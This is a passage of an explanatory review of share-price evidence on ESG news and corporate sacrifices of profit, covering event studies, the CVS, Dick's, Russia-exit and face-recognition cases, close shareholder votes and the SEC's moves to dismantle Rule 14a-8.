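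The two studies hardly conflict on environmental news. The average 11-day CAR was +0.07% for Krüger's 91 good environmental events and +0.80% for Flammer's. If the standard deviation of unexplained daily returns was 2%, the 0.73-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be chance. The studies' results are also consistent on how a company's record affects the reaction. For the 55 good-news articles that Flammer could match to KLD's ratings, the gain was larger when the company had more environmental concerns and smaller when it had more strengths, although the evidence for each is weak.

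### Ordinary news, and news that affects profits

Most ESG news is much less dramatic than an oil spill. *Every Little Helps?* (Capelle-Blancard and Petit, 2019) covers about 33,000 ESG news items on 100 large listed companies between 2002 and 2010. Analysts at Covalence, a Swiss firm, screened some 2,000 news items a day for events such as green awards, sponsorship programmes and rumours of job cuts (Capelle-Blancard and Petit, 2014 slides). Bad news lowered a company's value by 0.1% on average, and good news had no effect. Investors responded to media reports but ignored companies' own press releases and disclosures by campaign groups. A company that announces a precaution therefore gains little credit from investors.

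*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) found almost the same fall in share prices, 0.08% to 0.12%, across 44,859 incidents between 2007 and 2020 at 2,309 companies listed in the United States. Prices fell more when the incident was severe or an influential outlet reported it. Environmental incidents had a significant effect only when they were severe.

Serafeim and Yoon (2022) found the largest reactions. In *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, they used software to score news about 3,109 companies from 2010 to 2018 as good or bad. They also separated out financially material news, which covers subjects that the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board considers likely to affect profits in the company's industry. Data security might be material for a bank and water use for a brewer. The conference version of the paper, which has nearly the same sample, reports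 that good material news raised share prices by 0.60% on the day if at least three articles covered it. With at least five articles, good news raised prices by 2.18% and bad news lowered them by 0.70%. News that wasn't material had almost no effect.

| | Sample | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krüger | 2,116 events, 2001–2007 | −1.31% | −0.47% |
| Flammer | 273 articles, 1980–2009 | −0.65% | +0.84% |
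| Capelle-Blancard and Petit | About 33,000 items, 2002–2010 | −0.1% | No effect |
| Serafeim and Yoon, material news with at least five articles | Part of 111,020 company-days, 2010–2018 | −0.70% | +2.18% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit | 44,859 incidents, 2007–2020 | −0.08% to −0.12% | Not studied |

There are reasons to doubt the 2.18% figure. When Serafeim and Yoon measured the return on a portfolio that bought every company with such news, they got 0.62%. When they weighted companies by size, the gain was 3.18% on days with at least five articles but only 0.48% on days with more than seven. Journalists also write more about a company when its share price jumps, so choosing days with many articles partly means choosing days with large price moves. Much good material news may also involve no sacrifice. A summary of the research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021) gives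 an average gain of 1.87% for good news about matters such as product safety, quality and affordability, where improvements that help customers are also good business.

The contrast between material and immaterial news is more convincing. If investors bought shares because they approved of good conduct, news with no bearing on profits should also move prices. Serafeim and Yoon conclude that investors react for financial reasons, as the distinction between internalised risk and external harm would predict. Krüger's data also support this. Legal terms made up 2.3% of the words in his descriptions of bad events, compared with 1.0% for good events, which suggests that bad news often came with a lawsuit or a fine.

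Investors' expectations also affect the reaction. Serafeim and Yoon used each company's ESG rating from the day before to predict the tone of its news. Prices rose by 1.33% on unexpected good news and 0.45% on predicted good news, and fell by 0.60% on unexpected bad news. *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (2022), a companion paper by Serafeim and Yoon, found that prices respond less to news when rating firms disagree about the company. Santander Asset Management's summary of this research says that good news helps low-rated companies more than high-rated ones. This matches Krüger's and Flammer's findings about companies with poor records.

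Yoon, one of the two researchers, attributes their unusually positive results to better measurement and a later study period, when ESG mattered more to investors (*What ESG News Matters Most to the Market?*, 2023). The second explanation fits poorly with Flammer's finding that the reward for good environmental conduct had been shrinking for three decades.

### The backlash against ESG

Investors' interest in ESG then became a political issue in the United States. Several states passed laws against ESG investing, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. Sun, Zhang and Zhang found that the state laws led pension funds to cut some of their shareholdings within three quarters. American investors withdrew $21 billion from sustainable funds in 2025, and the year's last quarter was the thirteenth in a row with net withdrawals, according to Financial Planning's *Massive outflows, shifting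 interest*. Rising prices still left those funds with a record $368 billion, though the money behind ethical preferences was always small next to the American stock market as a whole.

Recent research mostly looks at how elections affected different kinds of company. *2024 US election* (Comincioli and Donadelli, 2026) compares green and polluting companies' shares after Trump's second victory. *Stock Price Rewards to Climate Saints and Sinners* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues) reports that companies in carbon-intensive industries gained, at least briefly, after his first victory in 2016. These studies measure what investors expected from a new government, not how they respond when a company behaves well or badly. But they suggest that if regulators become less likely to make companies pay for pollution, some of the risk companies bore becomes harm to others, and both the penalty for causing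 that harm and the reward for preventing it should shrink.

A direct test would compare reactions to similar news before and after the political turn. There seems to be no large study that does this yet, and Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data end in 2020. If the average penalty for an ordinary incident had halved from 0.10% to 0.05%, a researcher would need about 25,000 incidents from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming an unexplained daily movement of 2%.

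Companies have also changed what they announce. *ESG Shifting Tides*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that large American companies mentioned sustainability less in the documents they sent to shareholders before annual meetings in 2025, while mentions in the risk sections of their annual reports kept rising. Companies that still advertise their good conduct may be those with the best business reasons to do so. If so, the average reaction to good news could improve even if investors had become more hostile.

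### Prevention makes no news

BP's shares fell from $59.50 to $28.90 in the ten weeks after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. By 2012, BP had spent about $22 billion on cleanup and compensation and agreed to a settlement that could cost another $7.8 billion, according to press reports that Flammer cites. If a safety measure had prevented the spill, shareholders would have been far better off, but researchers would have had no event to study.

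The fall in a company's share price after it causes harm doesn't show whether preventing the harm would have been worth the cost. Krüger makes this point about his own results, noting that prevention could cost shareholders more than the occasional fall in the share price. He puts the median loss from a bad event at about $76 million. Suppose a safety programme halves the yearly chance of such an event from 10% to 5%. It would save shareholders an average of $3.8 million a year, so they would lose money if it cost more than that.

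In Krüger's averages, a company that pollutes and then cleans up does slightly better than one that was clean all along. The polluter's stock falls 3.0% when the harm comes out and rises 1.1% when it cleans up, a net loss of about 1.9%, while the clean company's stock falls 2.5% when it announces a further improvement. The difference is well within the noise, but the averages show no sign that investors reward a company for having avoided the harm.

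Investors could reward prevention in advance by paying more for the shares of careful companies, but they would have to know which companies are careful, and they learn very little from one year without an accident. Suppose they think it equally likely that a company has a 10% or a 5% yearly chance of an accident. After ten years without one, they should be 63% confident that it is the safer kind. For a rarer disaster, with a yearly chance of either 2% or 1%, ten years without one would raise their confidence from 50% to only 53%.

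## Companies that gave up profitable business on principle

A company that stops selling a harmful product does so publicly, on a known date, and often with an estimate of the sales it will lose, unlike one that quietly prevents an accident. If the harm falls on outsiders, the change in share price should show what investors think of giving up profit on principle. But most of the well-known cases are weaker tests of this, because the company gained something in return or gave up less than it seemed to.

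### CVS stops selling tobacco

On 5 February 2014 CVS Caremark, which ran more than 7,600 American pharmacies, announced that it would stop selling tobacco by 1 October. Its notice to investors, *Form 8-K Project Better Health* (2014), estimated that the company would lose about $2 billion of revenue a year and 17 cents of profit per share. Tobacco accounted for $1.5 billion of the revenue, according to Chain Store Age, and other things that smokers bought accounted for the rest. PBS reported that the $2 billion was 1.6% of the company's revenue. American shops rarely have to pay for the illnesses that cigarettes cause, so the harm from these sales was almost entirely external to the company.

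The shares fell 67 cents that day, or 1.0%, to close at $65.44 (Associated Press, *CVS and Level 3 are big market movers*, 2014). The S&P 500 lost 0.2% (Associated Press market report, 2014), so subtracting the index's return gives an abnormal return of about −0.8%.

If nothing had offset the lost profit, the shares should have fallen further. A profit of 17 cents a year for ever is worth $2.13 to investors who require an 8% return, or 3.2% of the share price. Tobacco sales were already declining, and if the lost profit would have shrunk by 3% a year anyway, it was worth $1.55, or 2.3% of the price. The shares fell by about a third of that lower figure. Perhaps investors believed CVS, which said it had found ways to make up the lost profit and left its five-year projections unchanged. But one day's return can't establish that. If the share's unexplained daily movement had a standard deviation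 of 1.2%, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.2% to +1.6%, which includes both the full loss with no offset and a moderate gain.

Unsurprisingly, three studies of this announcement disagree. Andersen and Bauhoff (2017), in *The Share Price Effect of CVS Health’s Announcement to Stop Selling Tobacco*, compared CVS with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other S&P 500 companies. They found a short-term fall for CVS, a gain for its close competitors and a fall for Altria, the largest American tobacco company. They interpret this to mean that investors expected smokers to shop elsewhere and thought other retailers might follow CVS.

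Gooding and Stephenson (2018), in *On business short-termism*, also found that CVS's shares fell about one percentage point on the day, while competitors' shares rose. A year later, however, CVS's share price had gone up about twice as much as its competitors'. Gooding and Stephenson take this as a sign that a company can accept a short-run loss for a long-run gain. But if a share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.2%, the standard deviation over a year is about 19%, so a large gap between CVS and a few rivals could easily be due to luck or unrelated news.

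*Corporate social responsibility and strategic company behaviour* (Liu, Li and Opara, 2018) instead reports positive abnormal returns around the announcement, even larger ones around 1 October, when the ban was due to take effect, and no net effect in the long term. The first result may depend on the window. *No Dip for CVS Following Tobacco Announcement* (Frizell, 2014) notes that CVS shares had risen 2.3% between the announcement and 11 February. CVS reported strong quarterly profits that day, so any window long enough to include it also captures the reaction to earnings. The October result is harder to believe, because investors had known the deadline for eight months and CVS had already removed tobacco from its shelves in early September.

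The tobacco exit reduced sales. In the last quarter of 2014, sales of everything except prescriptions fell 7.2% at comparable stores, and Drug Store News reports that they would have been about eight percentage points higher without the exit. In 2015 they fell 5%, and the exit again accounted for the whole decline, according to figures in Lorenzetti (2016). Goli and Chintagunta found that gross store sales fell by as much as 4% at a national pharmacy chain that dropped tobacco, according to the Foster School of Business' *Unhealthy Sales*. Some non-smokers may have preferred stores without tobacco, but they didn't spend enough to make up for the lost sales.

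CVS gained mostly outside its shops. It renamed itself CVS Health as it stopped selling cigarettes, and later committed $50 million to an anti-smoking campaign, which Fortune (2016) called part of an effort to bolster its image as a health-care company. Its Caremark business, which manages prescription-drug benefits for employers and insurers, also developed a network of tobacco-free pharmacies (Fox Business, *CVS Health stretches anti-tobacco push to new prescription drug network*). Patients whose plans used the network would pay extra to fill a prescription at a shop that sold cigarettes, and CVS's main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, still sold them.

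According to *Dick's Bold Move on Assault Rifles Is Also Good Business* (Wahba, 2018), leaving tobacco helped CVS's Caremark business win new contracts, though the loss of shoppers was still a problem for CVS four years later. If the new contracts made up for the 17 cents a share that CVS lost by dropping tobacco, shareholders gave up nothing, and CVS would have had a reason to drop it even if its managers didn't care about smoking. But outsiders can't tell which of those contracts Caremark would have won anyway.

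Some smokers probably benefited. A study commissioned by CVS found that people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS became 38% more likely to stop buying them (AJMC, *CVS Decision to Stop Tobacco Sales Reduced Cigarette Purchase*, 2017). But most of the sales seem to have moved to convenience stores and petrol stations.

### Dick's restricts gun sales

Dick's Sporting Goods was one of the largest gun sellers in the United States when a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The gunman had legally bought a shotgun from Dick's a few months earlier, though he used a different weapon in the attack. On 28 February the chief executive, Ed Stack, announced that the company would stop selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines, and would not sell guns to anyone under 21. Federal law protects gun dealers from most lawsuits over their customers'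 crimes, so this too was mainly an external harm.

Dick's Sporting Goods shares were up 1.4% after the company announced that it would restrict gun sales, according to WTOP's *Dick’s Sporting Goods Inc (DKS) Is Restricting Gun Sales* (2018). Newsday reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.1% that day, so the abnormal return was about +2.5%. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because it is only one standard error from zero if Dick's was as volatile as the average share in Brown and Warner's data.

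| | CVS | Dick's |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 5 February 2014 | 28 February 2018 |
| Estimated yearly sales lost | $2 billion | $150 million to $300 million |
| Share of revenue | 1.6% | 1.7% to about 3.4% |
| Share price that day | −1.0% | +1.4% |
| S&P 500 that day | −0.2% | −1.1% |

Two weeks later the shares fell by as much as 7.3% in a day after weak results. Fortune (2018) blamed price cuts by competitors and poor demand for items such as basketball shoes, and said the effect of the gun policy remained to be seen. Someone who compared only the late-February and mid-March share prices could have concluded that investors disliked the policy.

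Investors had little reason to worry on the day itself. Dick's had removed assault-style weapons from its main stores in 2012, after an earlier school shooting, and by 2018 sold them only at its 35 Field & Stream shops. Sales of hunting goods were already falling by more than 10% a year, and Wahba cites analysts at Wedbush Securities who estimated that the whole hunting business made up about a tenth of the company's sales.

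Dick's lost more than its rifle sales, because some hunters stopped shopping there altogether. The company estimated that it lost $150 million in sales in the first year, according to Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Stack later put the lost sales at about $250 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019), and *How Dick’s sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019) gives about $300 million. The lost profit was much smaller because guns have thin margins. The gunmaker Mossberg also refused to do business with Dick's.

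Supporters had promised to spend more at Dick's, but they soon drifted away. "Love is fleeting. Hate is forever," Stack told Bloomberg. In a Stanford survey that Bloomberg also described, 69% of respondents could name a product they had stopped buying because of a chief executive's politics, but only 21% could name one they had started buying for that reason. Walmart and the Kroger-owned chain Fred Meyer adopted parts of the same policy without facing similar anger. Most of the cost to Dick's seems to have come from going first, a pattern Mukherjee and colleagues also found in carmakers' recalls.

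Dick's later decisions make its sacrifice harder to measure. Later in 2018 it took all hunting goods out of ten stores and used the space for sports such as baseball. Sales jumped, so it did the same in 125 more. In March 2020 it announced that another 440 would follow, though it kept hunting departments in some rural areas (Washington Examiner, *Dick’s Sporting Goods to pull hunting sections*, 2020). By then Stack was making a commercial argument. *Dick’s to stop selling guns, hunting supplies at 440 more stores* (Davidson, 2020) reports that he told analysts hunting goods had some of the lowest margins in the shop. The change did cost money, and Retail Dive lists $57.7 million of restructuring charges for 2019.

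RetailWire's *Dick's is removing firearms from 440 more stores* (2020) reports that Dick's shares were up 12% before trading opened on the day of the 2020 announcement, but that profits and sales were well above forecasts. The whole market was also swinging wildly as the pandemic spread.

According to a Harvard Business School case study cited in Axios' *What happened when Dick's Sporting Goods took a stand on guns* (2022), clothing sales eventually made up for the early losses. If baseball bats earned more than rifles in the same space, Dick's had been forgoing profit by keeping the rifles, and it found this out because of the dispute over guns. The 2018 decision still looks like a matter of principle, since Stack expected it to lose money, but the later decisions would have made sense even for a retailer with no view on guns.

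### Leaving Russia

Many more companies faced a choice of this kind after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within weeks, hundreds said they would leave Russia or suspend their business there, although sanctions required only some to do so. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and colleagues at Yale kept a public list and graded each company from A, for leaving completely, to F, for continuing as before. In *It Pays for Companies to Leave Russia* (2022), they reported that the shares of companies that left had done better than the shares of those that stayed, and that for companies that had written off Russian assets, the gains in market value exceeded the write-offs.

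*Corporate Decisions in Times of War* (Tosun and Eshraghi, 2022) likewise found that companies that stayed in Russia did worse. *Corporate activism during the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Glambosky and Peterburgsky, 2022) found that the shares of companies that withdrew fell at first, then recovered within about two weeks. This suggests that withdrawing had little lasting effect on share prices, rather than raising them.

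Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of each company's value was in Russia before the war. Suppose one company has 1% of its value there and leaves, while another has 10% and stays. If investors treat all Russian assets as worthless once the war starts, the first company's stock falls by 1% and the second's by 10%. The company that left has outperformed by nine percentage points, even though neither decision affected the price. Companies with little in Russia also found it easiest to leave, so comparing returns since the invasion will tend to make leaving look better for shareholders than it was. Comparing companies in the same industry helps only if they had similar proportions of their value in Russia.

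Looking at the days around each announcement avoids this problem but creates others. BP announced on Sunday 27 February that it would give up its 19.75% stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft, and warned of accounting charges of up to $25 billion. On Monday its shares fell by about 4%, cutting its market value by roughly $4 billion, while Britain's FTSE 100 index lost 0.4%. The fall was far smaller than the charges partly because Russian shares had already collapsed, so investors had marked the stake down before BP gave it up. Another reason is that about $11 billion of the charges were old currency losses that made BP no poorer.

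Public pressure pushes the estimates the other way. A company facing a boycott may lose value before it announces its exit, then recover some of that value by leaving. In an event study, the recovery looks like a reward for exit, much as a recall can raise the share price when the defect is already public. But the boycott has turned an external harm into a risk for the company, and investors may simply be relieved that the risk is over.

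The announcements also came in clusters. McDonald's, Starbucks, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo all suspended business in Russia on 8 March, so their share price movements aren't four independent pieces of evidence. The S&P 500 rose by 2.6% the next day, which makes their abnormal returns less reliable. The right date to measure from is also debatable, since McDonald's closed its restaurants temporarily in March, said in May that it would sell them, and completed the sale in June.

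Many companies took far longer to leave. Evenett and Pisani, in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, counted companies from the European Union and the G7 that had Russian subsidiaries when the invasion began. By late November 2022, only about 8.5% had sold at least one, though Sonnenfeld's team disputed the method. After companies promised to leave, Russia made it expensive to do so by requiring departing owners to sell at steep discounts. The brewer Carlsberg announced its exit in March 2022 and found a buyer in June 2023, but the Russian state took control of the business the following month. A 2024 Reuters analysis put foreign companies' write-downs and lost revenue at more than $107 billion. Event studies from the spring of 2022 could capture those losses only to the extent that investors foresaw them.

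### Face recognition

Three technology companies limited their sales of face recognition within a few days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Critics had warned for years that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces and could help the police watch protesters. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon and Microsoft kept the product but restricted its use, and similar limits later brought Anthropic into conflict with the Pentagon.

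IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up very little when they declined to sell facial recognition to police. CNBC reported that IBM's product had not brought in significant revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches, according to a 2019 Washington Post article. Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology, so it gave up only possible future sales.

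No event study could detect losses this small. Amazon was worth about $1.3 trillion, so a typical unexplained daily movement of 1.5% would have changed its value by about $20 billion. Even if police sales had been worth $100 million to shareholders, that movement would have been 200 times as large. On 11 June the S&P 500 also fell by 5.9% and Microsoft by 5.4%, which would have hidden even a much larger effect.

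The limits have lasted fairly well. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and as of 2026 neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have lifted its restriction. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. But Amazon's ban is narrow. When the Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the software had many uses besides comparing faces and that nothing disclosed violated the ban.

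Of the three, IBM has kept its promise least well. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract to build the British government a biometrics system that includes face matching for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which covered only "general purpose" software and did not rule out a system built for one customer. American police could still buy face recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, so the three companies' restraint affected who sold the technology more than whether the police had it.

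## Shareholder votes on social and environmental proposals

CVS, Dick's and BP chose for themselves what to give up. Shareholder votes come closer to an experiment, because luck settles the closest ones.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sets out when a listed company must let its shareholders vote on a proposal from one of them (Ising, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*). Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi (2021) describe how the process worked between 2007 and 2019 in *Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders?* Anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could send it a proposal of up to 500 words. The proposal had to arrive at least 120 days before the company mailed its proxy statement, which lists what shareholders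 will vote on. A company that wanted to leave the proposal out could ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement action. The company might argue, for example, that the proposal interfered with its ordinary business or that it had already done what the proposal asked.

State law usually gives the board the authority to run the company, so a proposal that orders the board to do something is improper. Shareholders therefore "request" or "urge" action, and only 2.5% of the proposals in the study were binding. Boards can and often do ignore even a majority vote. Matsusaka and colleagues cite one estimate that companies carry out 12% of proposals that win a majority, and another of 31% for corporate governance proposals. An investor who wants to force a change usually has to replace directors, which costs far more than submitting a proposal.

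Shareholders can still use a proposal to bargain with a company. In 2016 the Humane Society, an animal welfare group, filed a proposal asking the clothing chain Ross Stores to have two different people serve as chief executive and chair of the board. It offered to withdraw the proposal if Ross would state on its website that it did not knowingly buy real fur. Shareholders withdraw about 30% of proposals before a vote, often because the company has conceded something.

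### Votes that barely pass

Companies whose shareholders approve a social proposal by a wide margin probably differ in many ways from companies whose shareholders reject one. But a company where 50.1% of votes favour the proposal should be much like one where 49.9% do. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as 50% of votes.

In May 2010, 45.6% of votes at the coal producer Massey Energy favoured a proposal on carbon dioxide emissions. Two days later, 51.2% of votes at the electricity company IDACORP favoured one on greenhouse gases. Comparing only these two companies would prove nothing, since Massey had lost 29 miners in an explosion the month before. Such differences should average out over many close votes.

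The method also works when investors anticipate the result. Suppose that passing a proposal would add 1% to a company's value, and that investors think it 60% likely to pass. The shares have already gained 0.6% by the day of the meeting. They rise by about another 0.4% if the proposal passes and fall by about 0.6% if it fails. The difference between the two outcomes is the full 1%. It would be the same at any other odds, provided investors gave the same odds to the companies whose proposals passed and those whose proposals failed.

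*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2013) covers 2,729 social and environmental proposals that went to a vote at American companies between 1997 and 2012. About three quarters got less than 20% support. Only 122 came within ten percentage points of the threshold for passing, and 61 within five.

Among the 122 votes, the average abnormal return on the day of the meeting was 1.07 percentage points higher when the proposal passed than when it failed. The difference was between 1.09 and 1.36 points in narrower bands around the passing threshold. The narrowest band, within 1.5 points of the threshold, contains nine votes, too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

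Flammer also used all 2,729 votes by fitting an equation of this form:

AR = a + b × Pass + f(v) + e

AR is the abnormal return on the day of the meeting, Pass is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed, and v is the winning or losing margin. The function f is a smooth curve, fitted separately on each side of the threshold, that accounts for any gradual relationship between a proposal's popularity and the share price. The coefficient b therefore measures the jump at the threshold. Her preferred estimate of b, which allows for several proposals at one meeting, is 0.92%, about two and a half standard errors from zero. Prices barely reacted over the following week.

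Boards can ignore these votes, so Flammer also estimated the value of carrying out a proposal. She divided 0.92% by 52%, her estimate of the chance that a company would carry it out, and got 1.77%. The 52% is a rough guess, because she had no record of what companies did. She instead used the rise in the number of strengths that the ratings firm KLD credited them with, which averaged 0.52 per company. That average could also mean that about a quarter of the companies gained two strengths each.

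The companies' later results were consistent with the rise in share prices. A year after the vote, return on assets was 0.43 percentage points higher where the proposal had narrowly passed than where it had narrowly failed, an increase of about 3% relative to its average level. Sales also grew faster, which Flammer takes as a sign that customers liked the policies, and labour productivity rose, which she takes as a sign that employees did. But she measures productivity as sales per employee, so the extra sales could also explain the rise in productivity.

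The gain on the day was about twice as large at companies with few KLD strengths. This resembles Krüger's data, where investors liked good conduct most at companies with poor records.

Managers could spoil the comparison by lobbying large investors whenever they expect a close vote, which would leave suspiciously few narrow defeats for management. Flammer found no such shortage in her data, although a test with so few close votes would probably miss a moderate amount of lobbying. In the abstract of the 2015 published version, she also warns that proposals with close votes differ from other proposals in several ways, so her findings don't show that social proposals benefit companies in general.

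### Climate reports, and what happens to rivals

Wang's *Climate Regulatory Risk and Shareholder Activism* applies the same method to votes from 2003 to 2020 and separates climate proposals to publish a report from proposals to take action, such as setting an emissions target. On the day of the vote, shares did better when a disclosure proposal narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed. The difference was 1.69% for votes within ten percentage points of the threshold, 2.07% within five and 5.47% within two and a half.

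The largest figure is hard to believe. For a company worth $20 billion, it would mean that a non-binding request for a climate report was worth about $1.1 billion. Only 3.8% of the 444 climate proposals passed, or about 17, so the estimate must depend on a handful of companies. Companies on either side of the threshold also differed in their environmental ratings before the vote. The 1.69% estimate is the safest of the three because it uses the most votes, and it is not far from Flammer's.

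Wang's data also cast doubt on Flammer's finding that gains were larger in "clean" industries. Flammer classed an industry as clean if many of its shareholder proposals were social or environmental. In Wang's sample, more than half of the climate proposals went to energy companies and utilities, so some of the industries Flammer classed as clean may pollute a lot.

A proposal that benefits one company may hurt its competitors. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Cao, Liang and Zhan, covers more than 3,000 American companies that had not held a vote themselves but whose products were similar to those of a company that had. Over the three days around a close vote, these competitors' shares did worse if the proposal passed than if it failed. The shares of the voting company's alliance partners did better if it passed.

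Competitors then copied the policy. Their average social rating the following year was 0.16 points (30% of a standard deviation) higher if the proposal had passed, and the effect was stronger when the companies' products were more alike. Cao and colleagues think competitors mostly copy other companies without considering whether the policy is profitable. Competitors' shares might therefore fall because investors expect them to bear the cost of copying, or because investors expect customers to leave for the company that acted first.

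If the second explanation is right and the voting company gains sales at its competitors' expense, an investor who owns the whole industry gains much less than the 0.92% Flammer found, and perhaps nothing. The copying is more encouraging for anyone who cares about the harm, since one narrow vote can change the conduct of companies that never held one. But the sample is less impressive than its size suggests, because its thousands of observations come from a small number of close votes. Massey alone had 49 competitors in the data, and IDACORP had 55.

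### Proposals that companies tried to block

Matsusaka and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when companies try to keep proposals off the ballot. Between 2007 and 2019, companies sent the SEC 3,903 requests for a no-action letter, covering about 37% of all proposals. The SEC's staff granted 55% of the requests and refused 28%, and shareholders withdrew their proposals before a decision in another 14% of cases. Investors couldn't be sure of the outcome in advance, so each decision gave them new information. If a company's shares rise when a proposal is blocked, investors presumably expected the proposal to cost them money.

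The table gives the average CAR when the SEC let the company exclude the proposal and when it refused. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and their standard errors.

| Trading days around the decision | Excluded | Refused | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 before to 1 after | +0.11% | +0.15% | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1 before to 3 after | +0.22% | +0.24% | −0.02 | 0.17 |
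| 1 before to 5 after | +0.26% | +0.21% | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 before to 10 after | +0.40% | +0.16% | +0.24 | 0.28 |

Share prices rose when the SEC allowed companies to exclude shareholder proposals, and the true effect was probably larger because investors often expected the decision. To correct for this, Matsusaka and colleagues divide each cumulative abnormal return by one minus the estimated probability of the decision, which gives a typical gain of about 0.7%. They conclude that investors saw the excluded proposals as harmful on average.

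But shares also rose when the SEC refused to let the company exclude the proposal and it went to a vote. Matsusaka and colleagues' explanation is that a dispute takes up managers' time, so any decision is good news because it ends the wait. Consistent with this, the average share lost 0.40% relative to the market while the company waited, and about 0.03% more for each extra day.

That is a large loss to attribute to distraction. For a company worth $20 billion, 0.40% is $80 million, far more than the 47 hours of work and roughly $48,000 that companies reported spending on a request in a 2009 survey. Perhaps investors also feared that managers would make costly concessions. Timing could matter too. Because 80% of the decisions came between January and March, anything else that held back these companies' shares early in the year would look like an effect of waiting.

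Relief that the dispute was over can't explain a preference for exclusion over a vote. In the model that Matsusaka and colleagues use, the difference between the two reactions measures how much investors expected a vote to reduce a company's value, as long as the SEC's decisions were unrelated to the proposals' effect on value. The difference is close to zero in the shorter windows and less than one standard error in the longest. Investors seem to have welcomed the end of the dispute, but these averages provide little evidence that they feared the vote.

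The average may combine two opposite effects. Further regressions in the paper imply that a vote lowered the value of highly profitable companies by 0.42% to 1.06% and raised the value of less profitable ones by about 0.3%. For social and environmental proposals alone, the gain after exclusion was never statistically significant.

### Why both results can be right

Flammer's result comes from the roughly 4% of proposals that nearly half of shareholders supported. Matsusaka and colleagues studied proposals that managers had challenged, and the gain after exclusion came mainly from those likely to get less than 40% of the vote. Investors could easily like the closely contested proposals behind Flammer's result and dislike the less popular ones that managers challenged.

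Flammer's comparison also leaves out the cost of dealing with a proposal, because companies where one narrowly passes and companies where one narrowly fails have both negotiated with the proponents, written a reply and held the vote. Excluding a proposal can save part of that cost. Suppose a proposal costs shareholders 0.1% in distraction and gains them 0.92% if it passes. Wang reports that only 2.7% of social and environmental proposals passed, so the expected gain is about 0.02%, which is less than the cost. Investors would then have good reason to bid up a company's shares both when the SEC lets it exclude a typical proposal and when one of the rare popular proposals passes.

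The content of the proposal also matters. A report costs little, and because the vote is advisory, the board can choose the least expensive response or do nothing. Shareholders seem to distinguish between requests for disclosure and requests for action. After the 2015 Paris climate agreement, support for climate disclosure rose by about six percentage points relative to other social and environmental proposals, while support for climate action hardly changed, according to Wang.

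In November 2021, the SEC unexpectedly made it harder for companies to exclude climate proposals. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that shares in companies with high emissions had an abnormal return of −1.6%. An article from USC Marshall, the business school where Matsusaka teaches, puts the loss at about $26 billion. The companies did not cut their emissions or promise larger cuts, so the article attributes the loss to the cost of dealing with proposals.

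The loss is weaker evidence than its size suggests. All the companies received the news on the same day, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow, so other climate news could have moved the same shares. Investors may also have expected emission cuts that never came.

None of these studies tests a binding decision to give up profit. The gains in Flammer's study come from measures that about half of shareholders already supported and that boards could weaken. A costly precaution against external harm would probably meet neither condition.

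### The SEC withdraws

Support for social and environmental proposals has fallen since 2021, and the SEC has been dismantling the process that puts them on the ballot. In October 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that companies could exclude advisory proposals if a lawyer certified that they were improper under the law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. He had "high confidence" that the SEC's staff would agree, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). No company tried this in the 2026 proxy season (*Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

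In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging requests to exclude proposals on any other ground. They would still send a letter of no objection, but they relied on the company's statement that it had good reason to exclude the proposal, according to Mondaq. In August 2026, they stopped answering requests entirely, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

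The change mattered at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and has stopped states from developing their own rules. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has also complained that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in a single season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority.

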